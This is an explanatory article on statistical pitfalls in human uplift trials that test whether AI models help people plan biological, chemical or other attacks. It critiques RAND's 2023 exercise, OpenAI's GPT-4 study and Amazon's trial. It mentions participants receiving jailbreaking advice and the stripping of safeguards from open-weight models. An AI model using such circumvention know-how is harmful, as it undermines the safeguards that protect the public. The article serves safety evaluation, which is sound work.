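# Statistical confounds in trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous things

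## What an uplift trial measures and how it can mislead

A human uplift trial measures how much an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give some participants access to the system, give others only an alternative such as internet search, set everyone the same task and compare the results. The difference that access makes is the uplift. The method comes largely from medicine and economics, and many trials measure benefits such as faster programming. A smaller number measure harm, using tasks that stand in for parts of a biological attack, a computer intrusion or an attempt at manipulation. Participants might write a plan for experts to mark, break into a practice network, or carry out a harmless laboratory procedure. AI developers and governments use the results to help decide whether a model is safe to release.

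### Why developers began to test people

Developers started by testing the model alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual methods: benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), ratings (people judge the model's answers) and red teaming (testers try to provoke harmful output). All of them leave out the user. Google, for example, asked specialists whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. An accurate answer shows what the model can produce, but not whether a beginner would think to ask the question, recognise a good answer or be able to act on it. Red teaming usually stops once harmful text appears, and testers seldom check what the same person could have found with a search engine.

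Another, practical reason was that many benchmarks are close to saturation, meaning that models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, note that uplift studies can offer harder tests that are closer to the real risk.

The two sorts of test can give different results, as they did in a large trial at Amazon. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 people, most with a little relevant schooling, to write attack plans in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Some had an unreleased model and others had only internet search, and the experts who graded the plans did not know which. The experts judged between 19% and 69% of the model-assisted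 work to be at expert level, depending on the domain. Yet under the trial's rules, only the radiological result counted as "material uplift".

Developers still test the model alone because this is far faster than running a trial with volunteers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists several such tests among its biological evaluations, including one on laboratory protocols and one on virology troubleshooting.

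### What rests on the results

Several companies have tied their safeguards to thresholds that read like descriptions of uplift. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For such models, the company plans to maintain filters against dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, and security against theft. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a threshold for "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and its wording, like Anthropic's, contains no number. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches this threshold needs security controls and, before external release, safeguards against misuse.

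In response to its trial, Amazon added training data aimed at the radiological findings, updated its content filter and tested again before wider deployment. Governments also rely on evaluations, of which uplift trials are one kind. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, point to the European Union's AI Act, which mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, and to laws in New York and California that require developers to report their evaluations publicly. They warn that a weak study can create false confidence or trigger needless obligations.

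### An invented trial

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies, which had a median of 110 participants. Suppose that a trial of similar size gives 100 science undergraduates a laboratory-planning task, which examiners mark as pass or fail. A computer randomly assigns 50 students to use an AI system and the internet (the treatment group) and 50 to use the internet alone (the control group). Fourteen students in the treatment group pass, as do ten in the control group.

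The researchers want to know how many people in the treatment group would have passed without the AI. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so the control group stands in for it. Random assignment makes the substitution fair because chance alone decides who gets the AI, so keener or more skilled volunteers don't systematically end up in one group. The groups can still differ by chance. If 20 of the 100 volunteers have laboratory experience, they will be split 14 to 6 or more unevenly about one time in thirteen.

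Even in a randomised trial, researchers must choose a counterfactual, and the policies differ on which to use. OpenAI's threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, in a separate threshold for novel weapons, gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon's trial used the public tools available at the time. Because AI is increasingly built into ordinary software, a control group using current tools has a higher baseline than one limited to 2021 tools, so the same model will tend to show less uplift against it. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model looks like a small step from the last baseline while total capability climbs.

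The size of the effect can also be reported in two ways. The risk ratio divides the treatment group's success rate by the control group's, so 28% over 20% gives 1.4. The risk difference subtracts one from the other, which gives 8 percentage points. (The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness.) The two can leave very different impressions. A rise from 1% to 2%, for example, is a risk ratio of 2 but a risk difference of only 1 percentage point. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it is easy to grasp and has no units. They treat an infinite ratio, which arises when the control group's performance is zero, as a sign of a new capability that calls for the closest scrutiny. In a trial of this size, though, one lucky pass in the treatment group would produce an infinite ratio if nobody in the control group passed.

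### "No significant difference" and "no meaningful difference"

Four extra passes out of 50 might be luck. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the AI made no difference. Here a standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.35. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so they would report no significant difference in this trial.

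That result leaves open whether the AI helps. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that the data do not rule out at that level, runs from a risk ratio of 0.69 to 2.85. These results would fit an AI system that cut the pass rate by almost a third or one that doubled it.

Suppose another team runs the same trial with 2,000 people in each group, and 424 pass with the AI and 400 without it.

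| | 50 people per group | 2,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Control group passes | 10 (20%) | 400 (20%) |
| Treatment group passes | 14 (28%) | 424 (21.2%) |
| Risk ratio (95% interval) | 1.40 (0.69 to 2.85) | 1.06 (0.94 to 1.20) |
| Risk difference (95% interval) | 8 points (−9 to 25) | 1.2 points (−1.3 to 3.7) |
| p-value | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Both trials have the same p-value, so both teams would report no significant difference. But only the larger trial is good evidence that the AI does not come close to doubling the pass rate.

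Whether that amounts to "no meaningful difference" depends on the margin, the smallest uplift that would matter for the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as their example of an effect that a trial should be able to detect. The small trial's interval lies well below five, so 50 people per group would provide some reassurance with that margin, but very little with a margin of two. Someone has to choose the margin before the results come in, or it will be tempting to choose one that the results satisfy. Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to follow up a non-significant result with an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within bounds fixed in advance.

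When planning a trial, researchers can calculate its power, which is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. If the AI doubled the pass rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with 50 people per group would find a statistically significant difference about 59% of the time. Raising the power to 80%, a common target, would take about 82 people per group. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 95%, which would take about 134. If the AI raised the pass rate only from 20% to 28%, the trial with 50 people per group would have a power of about 15%.

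This reasoning is hard to apply to the published record. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate nine public evaluations of AI on harmful tasks. Six have only non-significant results, and the table gives no effect size for four of those six. Without an effect size, a reader cannot tell whether a non-significant result resembles the left-hand column above or the right-hand one.

Amazon's decision rule has the same problem. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if a difference was at least 10% of the scoring scale and was also significant after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The difference had to meet both criteria in two separate comparisons, one for plans written from scratch and one for plans that participants revised. Each group had between 35 and 49 plans per domain. A difference that was not significant counted as no material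 uplift, however large it was. The verdict on the other three domains may well be right, but the rule gives the same result when there is no effect as when the trial was too small to confirm one. This limitation also applies to the retest after Amazon's fixes, which used the same framework and found that the model no longer crossed the thresholds.

### Bias, noise and poor measurement

Strictly, a confounder is something that differs between the groups in a trial and also affects the result, so that its effect is mistaken for the AI's. People often use "confound" for anything that spoils a trial, but confounders are only some of what goes wrong. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sorts the threats under several kinds of validity. For uplift trials, it helps to distinguish between bias, noise and poor measurement. One way to tell them apart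 is to imagine the same trial with a hundred times as many people.

Bias means the comparison is unfair. Suppose the undergraduates could choose their own group, and the more motivated ones chose the AI. Part of the gap between the groups would then reflect motivation, and a bigger trial would narrow the confidence interval without removing that error.

Noise means that the trial is too small to separate the effect from luck, so adding participants helps. The accidental 14-to-6 split in laboratory experience is noise, because random assignment evens out such imbalances as the groups grow, and the confidence interval already accounts for them.

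Poor measurement means the scale cannot show the difference. If the task were so easy that 48 of the 50 control participants passed, the risk ratio would be only 1.04 even if everyone in the treatment group passed. Adding participants would not change that, so the researchers would need a harder task.

Even a trial free of all three problems measures uplift only on the pathways it tests. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that researchers have to narrow a misuse scenario to a few pathways to study it at all, and that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on the others.

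### Which way each error pushes

A trial can produce a false alarm, by finding dangerous uplift where there is none, or false reassurance, by missing dangerous uplift that exists. Most familiar problems tend to cause one of these errors in particular, although a few can cause either.

Practice effects make a false alarm more likely when the same people work first without the AI and then with it, because some of the improvement comes from having done the task before. Amazon's comparison of revised plans is vulnerable to this because participants used the model on a second day to improve their own first-day plans, and no group spent a second day revising without it. Regression to the mean has a similar effect when researchers pick people for their low scores, since those people will tend to do better next time even without help. Control participants who resent not getting the AI may stop trying,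 which makes the treatment group look better by comparison. Running many tests also makes a false alarm more likely, since each test can produce a statistically significant result by chance.

Contamination instead shrinks the measured uplift, because control participants who secretly use AI make the two groups more alike. The uplift also shrinks if control participants work harder to prove they can manage without AI. Ceiling and floor effects, where nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails, hide real differences, and inconsistent marking tends to blur them. A strict correction for multiple tests also tends to obscure real differences, which is why Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected p-values.

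When the weakest participants drop out of the control group, those who remain are stronger on average, so the measured uplift falls. Dropout would inflate the uplift if the weak participants left the treatment group instead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gets this direction wrong in its example of struggling control participants who quit, where it lists the result as an inflated AI effect.

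People may try harder because a tool is new and exciting, or do badly because they have not yet learned to use it, so novelty can bias the result in either direction. If one group happens to have more skilled people, the result is biased in that group's favour.

Noise mostly leads to false reassurance, at least when readers take a non-significant result as a sign of safety. It also distorts significant results. With ten passes in the control group, the invented trial needs 19 in the treatment group, a risk ratio of 1.9, for a p-value below 0.05. If the true ratio were 1.4, any significant increase with ten control passes would exaggerate it.

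A reassuring trial result can also go out of date as models improve and users learn. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial that had not shown the expected uplift. They found that the models had often given participants wrong advice and that 2026 models gave better advice. An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner with AI may show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

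How strict a statistical test should be depends on which error is worse. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so they ask for high power and lenient corrections. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005 before anyone announces a new effect of AI, arguing that early false positives set bad precedents. With 50 people per group, that threshold would cut the chance of detecting a true doubling from about 59% to about 26%. The stricter standard makes sense for claims that AI helps, but it becomes dangerous when a non-significant result counts as passing a safety test. *Principles and Guidelines* itself warns that a non-significant result does not imply the absence of an effect.

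Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, go further and argue that laboratory studies of this kind cannot rely on traditional statistical significance at all, and should weigh the numbers together with qualitative observations of what participants did. This is reasonable when a laboratory can take only a few people, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever weighs the evidence, and in many of these trials that is the company that wants to release the model.

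## RAND's attack-planning exercise of 2023: differences in skill between teams

Random assignment evens out differences in skill only when there are enough people or teams. In 2023, the research organisation RAND ran an exercise to test whether chatbots helped people plan a biological attack, with twelve teams in the main comparison. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported no significant difference and concluded that such planning was beyond the AI models of the time. But the teams differed so much that the scores alone are weak support for that conclusion.

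### How the exercise worked

Forty-five researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the company Gryphon Scientific, played malicious planners in teams of three. The organisers suggested that each of the twelve main teams include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models.

The exercise had four scenarios, with fictional attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, one had the internet and a model labelled LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND randomly assigned these tools to the teams. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an operational plan. Every team received a two-page guide to using chatbots, with advice on jailbreaking, or getting round a model's refusals.

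Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. They scored the plans alone, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then scored them again. The main outcome, viability, was the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product), which penalises lopsided plans. One team got 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its viability score was 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

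### A small difference with a wide interval

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points lower than the four without one. The p-value was 0.64.

If the twelve teams are treated as independent, these scores give a 95% confidence interval of −1.25 to +0.80 points for the effect of AI. Another approach is to average the two AI teams' scores in each scenario and subtract the internet-only team's score, which gives differences of −0.78, −0.15, −0.76 and +0.81. The interval is then −1.41 to +0.97. Pairing the teams removes differences in difficulty between scenarios, but it leaves only four numbers for estimating random variation, so the interval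 is wider. With either method, the data are consistent with AI making plans more than a point worse or 0.8 points better.

Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Both figures are optimistic. Teams varied so much that a difference had to be slightly more than 1.0 to be significant, so the exercise would have missed a true effect of 1.0 about half the time. For 80% power, the effect would have had to be about 1.4 points. The sample needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting an effect of 0.22 takes about 20 times as many teams as detecting one of 1.0, rather than ten times.

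The main comparison rests on only twelve plans, four of them from the control group, because each team of three wrote one plan together and so produced one score. Having eight judges made each score more reliable but did not increase the number of plans. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the early evidence, gives the sample size as 45, which overstates the amount of data because it counts people rather than plans.

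With only four control teams, one unusual team could change the result substantially. The internet-only team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and the authors suspected that it had underperformed. Without scenario 4, the AI teams would have been 0.57 points behind the internet-only teams instead of 0.22.

### The three added teams

Three more teams worked on scenario 3, all with a model. Two had operational experience but little background in biology or AI. The one that used LLM A scored 2.12, and the one that used LLM B scored 1.25. The third team knew language models very well but had no biological or operational experience. It used LLM B and scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams. Three teams that used LLM B on the same scenario scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24.

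The top score is not comparable with the others. The organisers added the top-scoring team after seeing others struggle to get useful answers, and it started and finished late. Only four experts judged its plan, and they never met to discuss it. Such discussions lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point would leave the team at about 4.7, below the 5.11 scored by one of the main teams. Its chat logs also showed little sign that AI had helped. RAND attributed its high biology score mainly to careful reading of published research.

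Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team appeared to matter more than access to a model. Walsh (2024), in a critique for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, singled this out as a valuable insight. It is plausible, but three extra teams can't establish it, because their members weren't randomly assigned and only one team had the background credited with the high score. A commenter in the forum discussion *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* suggested that people who are good at jailbreaking may also be good at thinking creatively about harm, or that the high score may just be noise.

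There was also no internet-only team with either background. The two inexperienced teams did badly with AI, but they might have done even worse without it.

If RAND is right about team composition, its main result is less reassuring, because the more teams differ for reasons other than AI, the larger AI's effect must be for a trial of this size to detect it.

### Measuring skill before assigning the AI

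Mouton and colleagues suggested using more teams in future and standardising their skills better. Researchers can also measure skill with a pretest and take it into account. The pretest could be a short planning task on an unrelated topic, marked in the same way as the main task. It has to come before anyone gets the AI, so that the AI can't affect the score. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, recommend taking such a baseline measurement in any randomised trial whose outcome is a score on a continuous scale.

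An uplift trial needs to measure participants' skill with AI as well as their knowledge of the subject. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed dealt with uneven skill by selecting recruits for their AI skill, giving everyone introductory training, stratifying the random assignment or adjusting for skill in the analysis.

Stratified randomisation means assigning people at random within subgroups of similar people. In the invented trial of undergraduates, the researchers would randomly assign half of the 20 with laboratory experience to each group, then do the same with the other 80. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this kind of procedure for trials with fewer than 500 participants.

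RAND's design already balanced the groups by scenario. With a pretest, the organisers could also have given each scenario to three teams with similar scores and then chosen at random which of them got access to the AI. Some scenarios would have had stronger teams than others, but the comparison within each scenario would have been fairer.

Covariate adjustment accounts for skill in the analysis by comparing each team's final score with the score its pretest would predict. Suppose teams one point higher on the pretest tend to score 0.7 points higher on the final task, and the AI teams averaged 0.4 points lower on the pretest than the other teams. Their pretest scores would then predict a final average 0.28 points behind, even if the AI had no effect. If they finished 0.22 points behind, the adjusted estimate of the AI's effect would be a gain of 0.06 points.

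Adjustment also makes the estimate more precise, because the pretest explains some of the variation that would otherwise count as luck. If the correlation between pretest and final score is ρ, the variance left over is the original variance multiplied by 1 − ρ². The required sample shrinks by the same factor, as the formulas in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* show:

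n per group = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 − ρ²) / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores (their typical distance from the average), δ is the effect to detect, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. RAND's main teams had a standard deviation of about 0.9 within each group. To detect an effect of half a point, a trial with that much variation would need the following numbers of teams:

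| Correlation ρ | Share of variance left (1 − ρ²) | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pretest) | 1.00 | 51 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 39 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 26 |

A good pretest can therefore halve the size of the trial, but a weak one is hardly worth giving. *Power Analysis and Sample Size Planning in ANCOVA Designs* gives a similar example with three groups, in which a correlation of 0.5 reduces the total sample needed from 63 to 48.

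Subtracting the pretest score from the final score can increase the variance. If both scores have the same variance and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the final score alone. With a correlation of 0.3, the difference has 40% more variance than the final score.

Researchers should choose the covariates before seeing the results, so that they can't try several and report the most convenient. They also should not adjust for anything that happens after teams are assigned, such as how often a team consulted the model, because the AI may have affected it.

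None of this would have been enough in an exercise with only twelve teams. Even a pretest that correlated at 0.7 with the final scores would have narrowed RAND's confidence interval by less than a third.

### Whether AI helps some people more than others

Balancing the groups on skill makes the estimate of AI's average effect fairer and more precise. Whether AI helps beginners more than experts is a separate question that takes far more data to answer.

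Suppose half the teams in a trial are experienced. The estimates of uplift for experienced and inexperienced teams then use half the data each, so each has twice the variance of the overall estimate. These variances add, so the difference between the two estimates has four times the variance of the overall estimate. Detecting a difference in uplift as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times the sample, and *Principles and Guidelines* gives the same figure. Without a pretest, the trial in the table above needs 102 teams to detect an average effect of half a point. It would need about 408 to detect a half-point difference in uplift between experienced and inexperienced teams, and more than 1,600 to detect a quarter-point difference.

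*Principles and Guidelines* recommends naming the groups in advance and testing directly whether AI's effect differs between them. Testing each group separately and comparing the p-values can mislead. Suppose that AI adds 0.6 points for beginners, with a p-value of 0.04, and 0.4 points for experts, with a p-value of 0.17. These results don't show that AI helps only beginners, because the two effects differ by just 0.2 points and the p-value for that difference is about 0.63. The same applies to trials that recruit experts and students as separate cohorts, as OpenAI did in its GPT-4 study.

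Whether a model's effect depends on the user's skill can matter for safety decisions, since a model that did nothing for experts might still help beginners a great deal. RAND's exercise took a first look at this with two inexperienced teams, but it had no matching control team for them, so it could not show uplift of any size.

### Was attack planning beyond the models?

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was "beyond the capability frontier" of the models available in summer 2023. The plans' low scores and the chat logs support this better than the significance test does. No plan scored 7 or higher, the "satisfactory" part of the scale. Even if AI had added 0.80 points, the top of the first interval, the average would have risen only from 3.52 to 4.32, and a score of 4 means a plan with multiple flaws. The researchers also read the chat logs and found nothing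 that gave the AI teams a meaningful advantage over the internet. One team with LLM A said it had "defaulted to using Google instead", and some users of LLM B said that checking its answers slowed them down.

The logs showed that LLM A refused many detailed questions. A refusal is evidence about a model's safeguards, and the model may well be capable of answering. RAND's exercise did not include models without safeguards, or models that someone had trained further for the task. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that a team could probably remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public.

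RAND acknowledged that two other problems could have produced the null result even if the models were dangerous. The participants might have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, or the design of the exercise might have kept them from producing a viable plan.

The separate marks for operational feasibility are also compatible with a large benefit from LLM A in that part of the task. Teams with the model scored 0.88 points higher than the control teams (p = 0.14), with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to +2.3. This was the only favourable result among four comparisons, and the logs don't clearly link it to the model, so it may well be luck.

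Walsh argued that RAND had overstated its result, because the exercise tested only planning and not the ability to carry out an attack. He also objected that nobody could tell which models the teams had used, and that a single score hides the different reasons why plans fail. He added that the same differences might have been statistically significant with many more participants. That is true, but RAND's main comparison favoured the control group, so the same difference in a larger trial would have been evidence that AI made the plans worse. The more serious problem is that the confidence interval is wide enough to include a benefit from AI.

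The scores do support the narrower claim that two models with their safeguards in place probably did not raise the average viability of plans by more than about a point. Whether that is reassuring depends on how large an increase would matter. Mouton and colleagues defined a meaningful advantage as useful information that was not otherwise readily accessible, which does not translate into a number of points. They also wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

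Peppin and colleagues noted the small samples in the early studies, including RAND's, but still concluded that access to information through current models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. After RAND's exercise, Meta ran a similar one, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which teams of two had six hours to plan a biological or chemical attack. Meta found no significant uplift and judged the risk from releasing its models to be low. It had done a power analysis beforehand to check that the sample was large enough, though how large a sample needs to be depends on the size of the effect in question. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for developers to be clear about what an uplift study does and does not have the power to detect.

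Small trials still inform release decisions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning trial with novices that compared the Beam model with another AI model, Kimi K3. Beam appeared to give less help, but its developer acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and treated it as one piece of evidence among several.

RAND has since published a much more worried assessment. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three models from 2024, found that they gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus, and concluded that such models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. This doesn't contradict the 2023 exercise, since the models were newer and the task was different. The study also didn't measure uplift, because it had no control group.

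## OpenAI's GPT-4 study of 2024: many tests on few people

In January 2024, the month RAND published its report, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which describes a trial of individuals rather than teams. The trial had 100 independent participants, compared with RAND's twelve teams. Those with GPT-4 scored somewhat higher on average, but none of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that a simpler analysis would have given a significant result.

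### The design and the main results

The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use the internet and, if they wished, GPT-4.

Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task concerned a different process and biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into one plan. Each participant did all five tasks in a random order, so practice and fatigue didn't always affect the same task. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and only two of the 100 participants ran out of time.

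OpenAI measured five outcomes for each task. An outside expert scored accuracy (whether the answer included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out) and innovation, each from 1 to 10. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an AI grader checked them again. The experts did not know which participants had used GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and asked participants how difficult they had found the task.

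| Average gain with GPT-4 (points) | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Innovation scores were low in every group, and OpenAI found no clear effect on time or perceived difficulty. It concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

### How the Bonferroni correction works

OpenAI compared the groups using one-sided t-tests, which look for a difference between two averages in one direction only. It ran one test for each combination of five outcomes, five tasks and two cohorts, making 50 comparisons.

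If GPT-4 had no effect on anything, each test would still have a 5% chance of a significant result. Fifty tests would produce 2.5 false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.001. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most the sum of the separate chances, 50 × 0.001, or 5%.

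That guarantee holds even when the tests overlap, but the correction is then stricter than necessary. For example, an answer's accuracy and completeness are probably correlated, so testing both adds less risk of a false positive than two unrelated tests would.

OpenAI did not state how many comparisons it corrected for, so the figure of 50 is only an illustration. It shows what a correction of this kind can cost. Rearranging the sample-size formula from the previous section, without a pretest, gives the smallest effect that a test with n people per group will usually detect, in standard deviations:

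d = (z₁ + z₂) × √(2/n)

Here z₁ depends on the significance threshold, and z₂ is again 0.84, for 80% power. With 25 people per group, the results are:

- **One test at 0.05:** (1.64 + 0.84) × 0.283 = 0.70 standard deviations
- **Corrected for 50 tests:** (3.09 + 0.84) × 0.283 = 1.11 standard deviations

The formula slightly overstates power for groups this small. Even by this formula, if the true effect on a task were 0.70 standard deviations, the correction would cut the chance of detecting it from 80% to about 25%. Restoring 80% power would take about 63 people per group instead of 25.

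OpenAI cautioned that such methods aim to prevent false positives, but that in tests of a model's risk "false negatives are potentially much more costly". Vaccaro and colleagues later argued the same.

### Was the correction a mistake?

According to the footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else and so had made no correction. OpenAI gives no p-value and does not specify whether this applies to the experts, the students or everyone together. It is unlikely to apply to the students alone, because with 25 people per group, their gain of 0.25 points would be significant only if their total scores, averaged over the five tasks, had a standard deviation of at most about half a point. That would be very little variation on a ten-point scale.

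Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in his newsletter that OpenAI had misanalysed its data and underreported the risk. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is for fishing expeditions, in which researchers run many unrelated tests with no prior hypothesis and report whatever comes up. He argued that OpenAI's study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, which a single test could answer.

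Marcus is right about this. Averaging each person's five accuracy scores also gives a better measure than any one task, because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel out. Suppose GPT-4 raised accuracy by half a standard deviation on every task, and each person's scores on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.3. The chances of detecting the effect with 25 people per group would then be roughly:

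| Test | Threshold | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over five tasks | 0.05 | 85% |
| Accuracy on one task | 0.05 | 55% |
| Accuracy on one task, corrected for 50 tests | 0.001 | 9% |

A real effect could therefore easily produce a significant total and no significant result on any single task.

The correction is appropriate if researchers want to say which stages a model helps with, or if any one positive result is enough to raise an alarm. In Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material if any single metric met their criteria, so without a correction each added metric would have made a false alarm more likely. OpenAI could have tested overall accuracy first, without a correction, and then applied the correction to tests of the separate tasks.

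OpenAI would have had to choose that order in advance. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends naming one primary outcome before the experiment begins, or a combination of outcomes with fixed weights. OpenAI did not say that it did this, and a researcher who picks total accuracy after seeing the results could instead have picked completeness, or looked only at the experts. This is a modest worry, because accuracy was the natural choice. But if the footnote's test was one-sided, like the others, a p-value just under 0.05 would be just under 0.10 in the more usual two-sided test. The footnote's result is evidence of uplift, though perhaps not strong evidence.

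Walsh wrote that the results would have been statistically significant without the correction, but in the footnote OpenAI concedes this only for total accuracy.

Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that on all five tasks, more experts reached a high score with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results aren't independent, because they came from the same people. If the 25 experts with GPT-4 happened to be more able, they would tend to do better on every task. If the correlation between tasks were 0.5, chance alone would put that group ahead on all five about one time in six. The same problem affects a prediction he quoted from a colleague, that a combined analysis would be "massively significant" because nine of ten comparisons favoured GPT-4.

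Marcus also complained that OpenAI had named neither its statistical test nor its p-value. An appendix does name the test, a t-test, and describes a second test that gave the same results. But OpenAI did not report the p-value for total accuracy, the most important number in this dispute.

He was also right that a non-significant result cannot show that a model is harmless. OpenAI did not claim that it could, and called its finding inconclusive. Its phrase "at most a mild uplift" is harder to defend, because "at most" describes an upper limit and 0.88 points is the central estimate. If the footnote refers to a one-sided test of the experts' scores, the 95% confidence interval could reach about 1.9 points. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew how large a gain would be dangerous, so it had no basis for calling a gain of that size mild.

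Later developers have sometimes gone further. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, the developer cited a small sample and an outlier, then wrote that it could "only conclude" that neither of the two models in its trial offered novices material uplift. A small sample with an outlier does not support that conclusion.

### Turning scores into pass or fail

OpenAI also tried to judge whether the gains mattered in practice. It treated an accuracy score of at least 8 out of 10 as a cause for concern and counted how many people reached it. On the formulation task, one of the 25 experts without GPT-4 reached that score, compared with four of the 25 with GPT-4.

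Marcus pointed to this as a possible fourfold increase in success. The risk ratio is 4, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 33. If one more person in the control group had reached 8, the ratio would have been 2. OpenAI used Barnard's exact test, which suits small counts, and found no significant differences. For the formulation task, the one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.12.

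Vaccaro and colleagues' table of published trials lists an uplift ratio of 1.15 for the same study. So the apparent size of the effect depends heavily on the task chosen and on whether one compares scores or counts passes.

A cut-off discards most of the information in a score. With a cut-off of 8, an expert who improves from 3 to 7 doesn't change the result, while one who improves from 7 to 8 counts as a complete success. If scores follow a bell curve, raising everyone's score by about 0.76 standard deviations would raise the pass rate from 4% to 16%. With 25 people per group, a one-sided t-test on the scores would detect that increase about 85% of the time, compared with only about 40% for Barnard's test on the number of passes.

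High scores are still worth examining because only a 10 represented successful completion of a task, and a rise from 2 to 3 might make no practical difference to an attacker. The same increase in the average score could come from a small gain for everyone or a large gain for a few people who were already close to succeeding. But very few people scored 9 or 10 except on the ideation task, so OpenAI could not learn much from the cut-offs closest to success.

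OpenAI checked whether its choice of 8 as the cut-off had determined the result. The pattern was similar with a cut-off of 7, as more experts passed with GPT-4 but the difference was not significant. OpenAI also counted the tasks each person passed. For experts, the effect on this count was moderately large but again not significant. The cut-off is more useful as a second analysis, fixed in advance, alongside a comparison of the full scores.

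The accuracy scores had lost some information before OpenAI applied any cut-off. A participant who missed a preliminary step got no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it. As Walsh noted, someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who found nothing. The rule makes sense as a model of an attack, since a missing step can stop everything after it, but it also means GPT-4 could have helped with many later steps without raising the score.

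### Experts and students used different models

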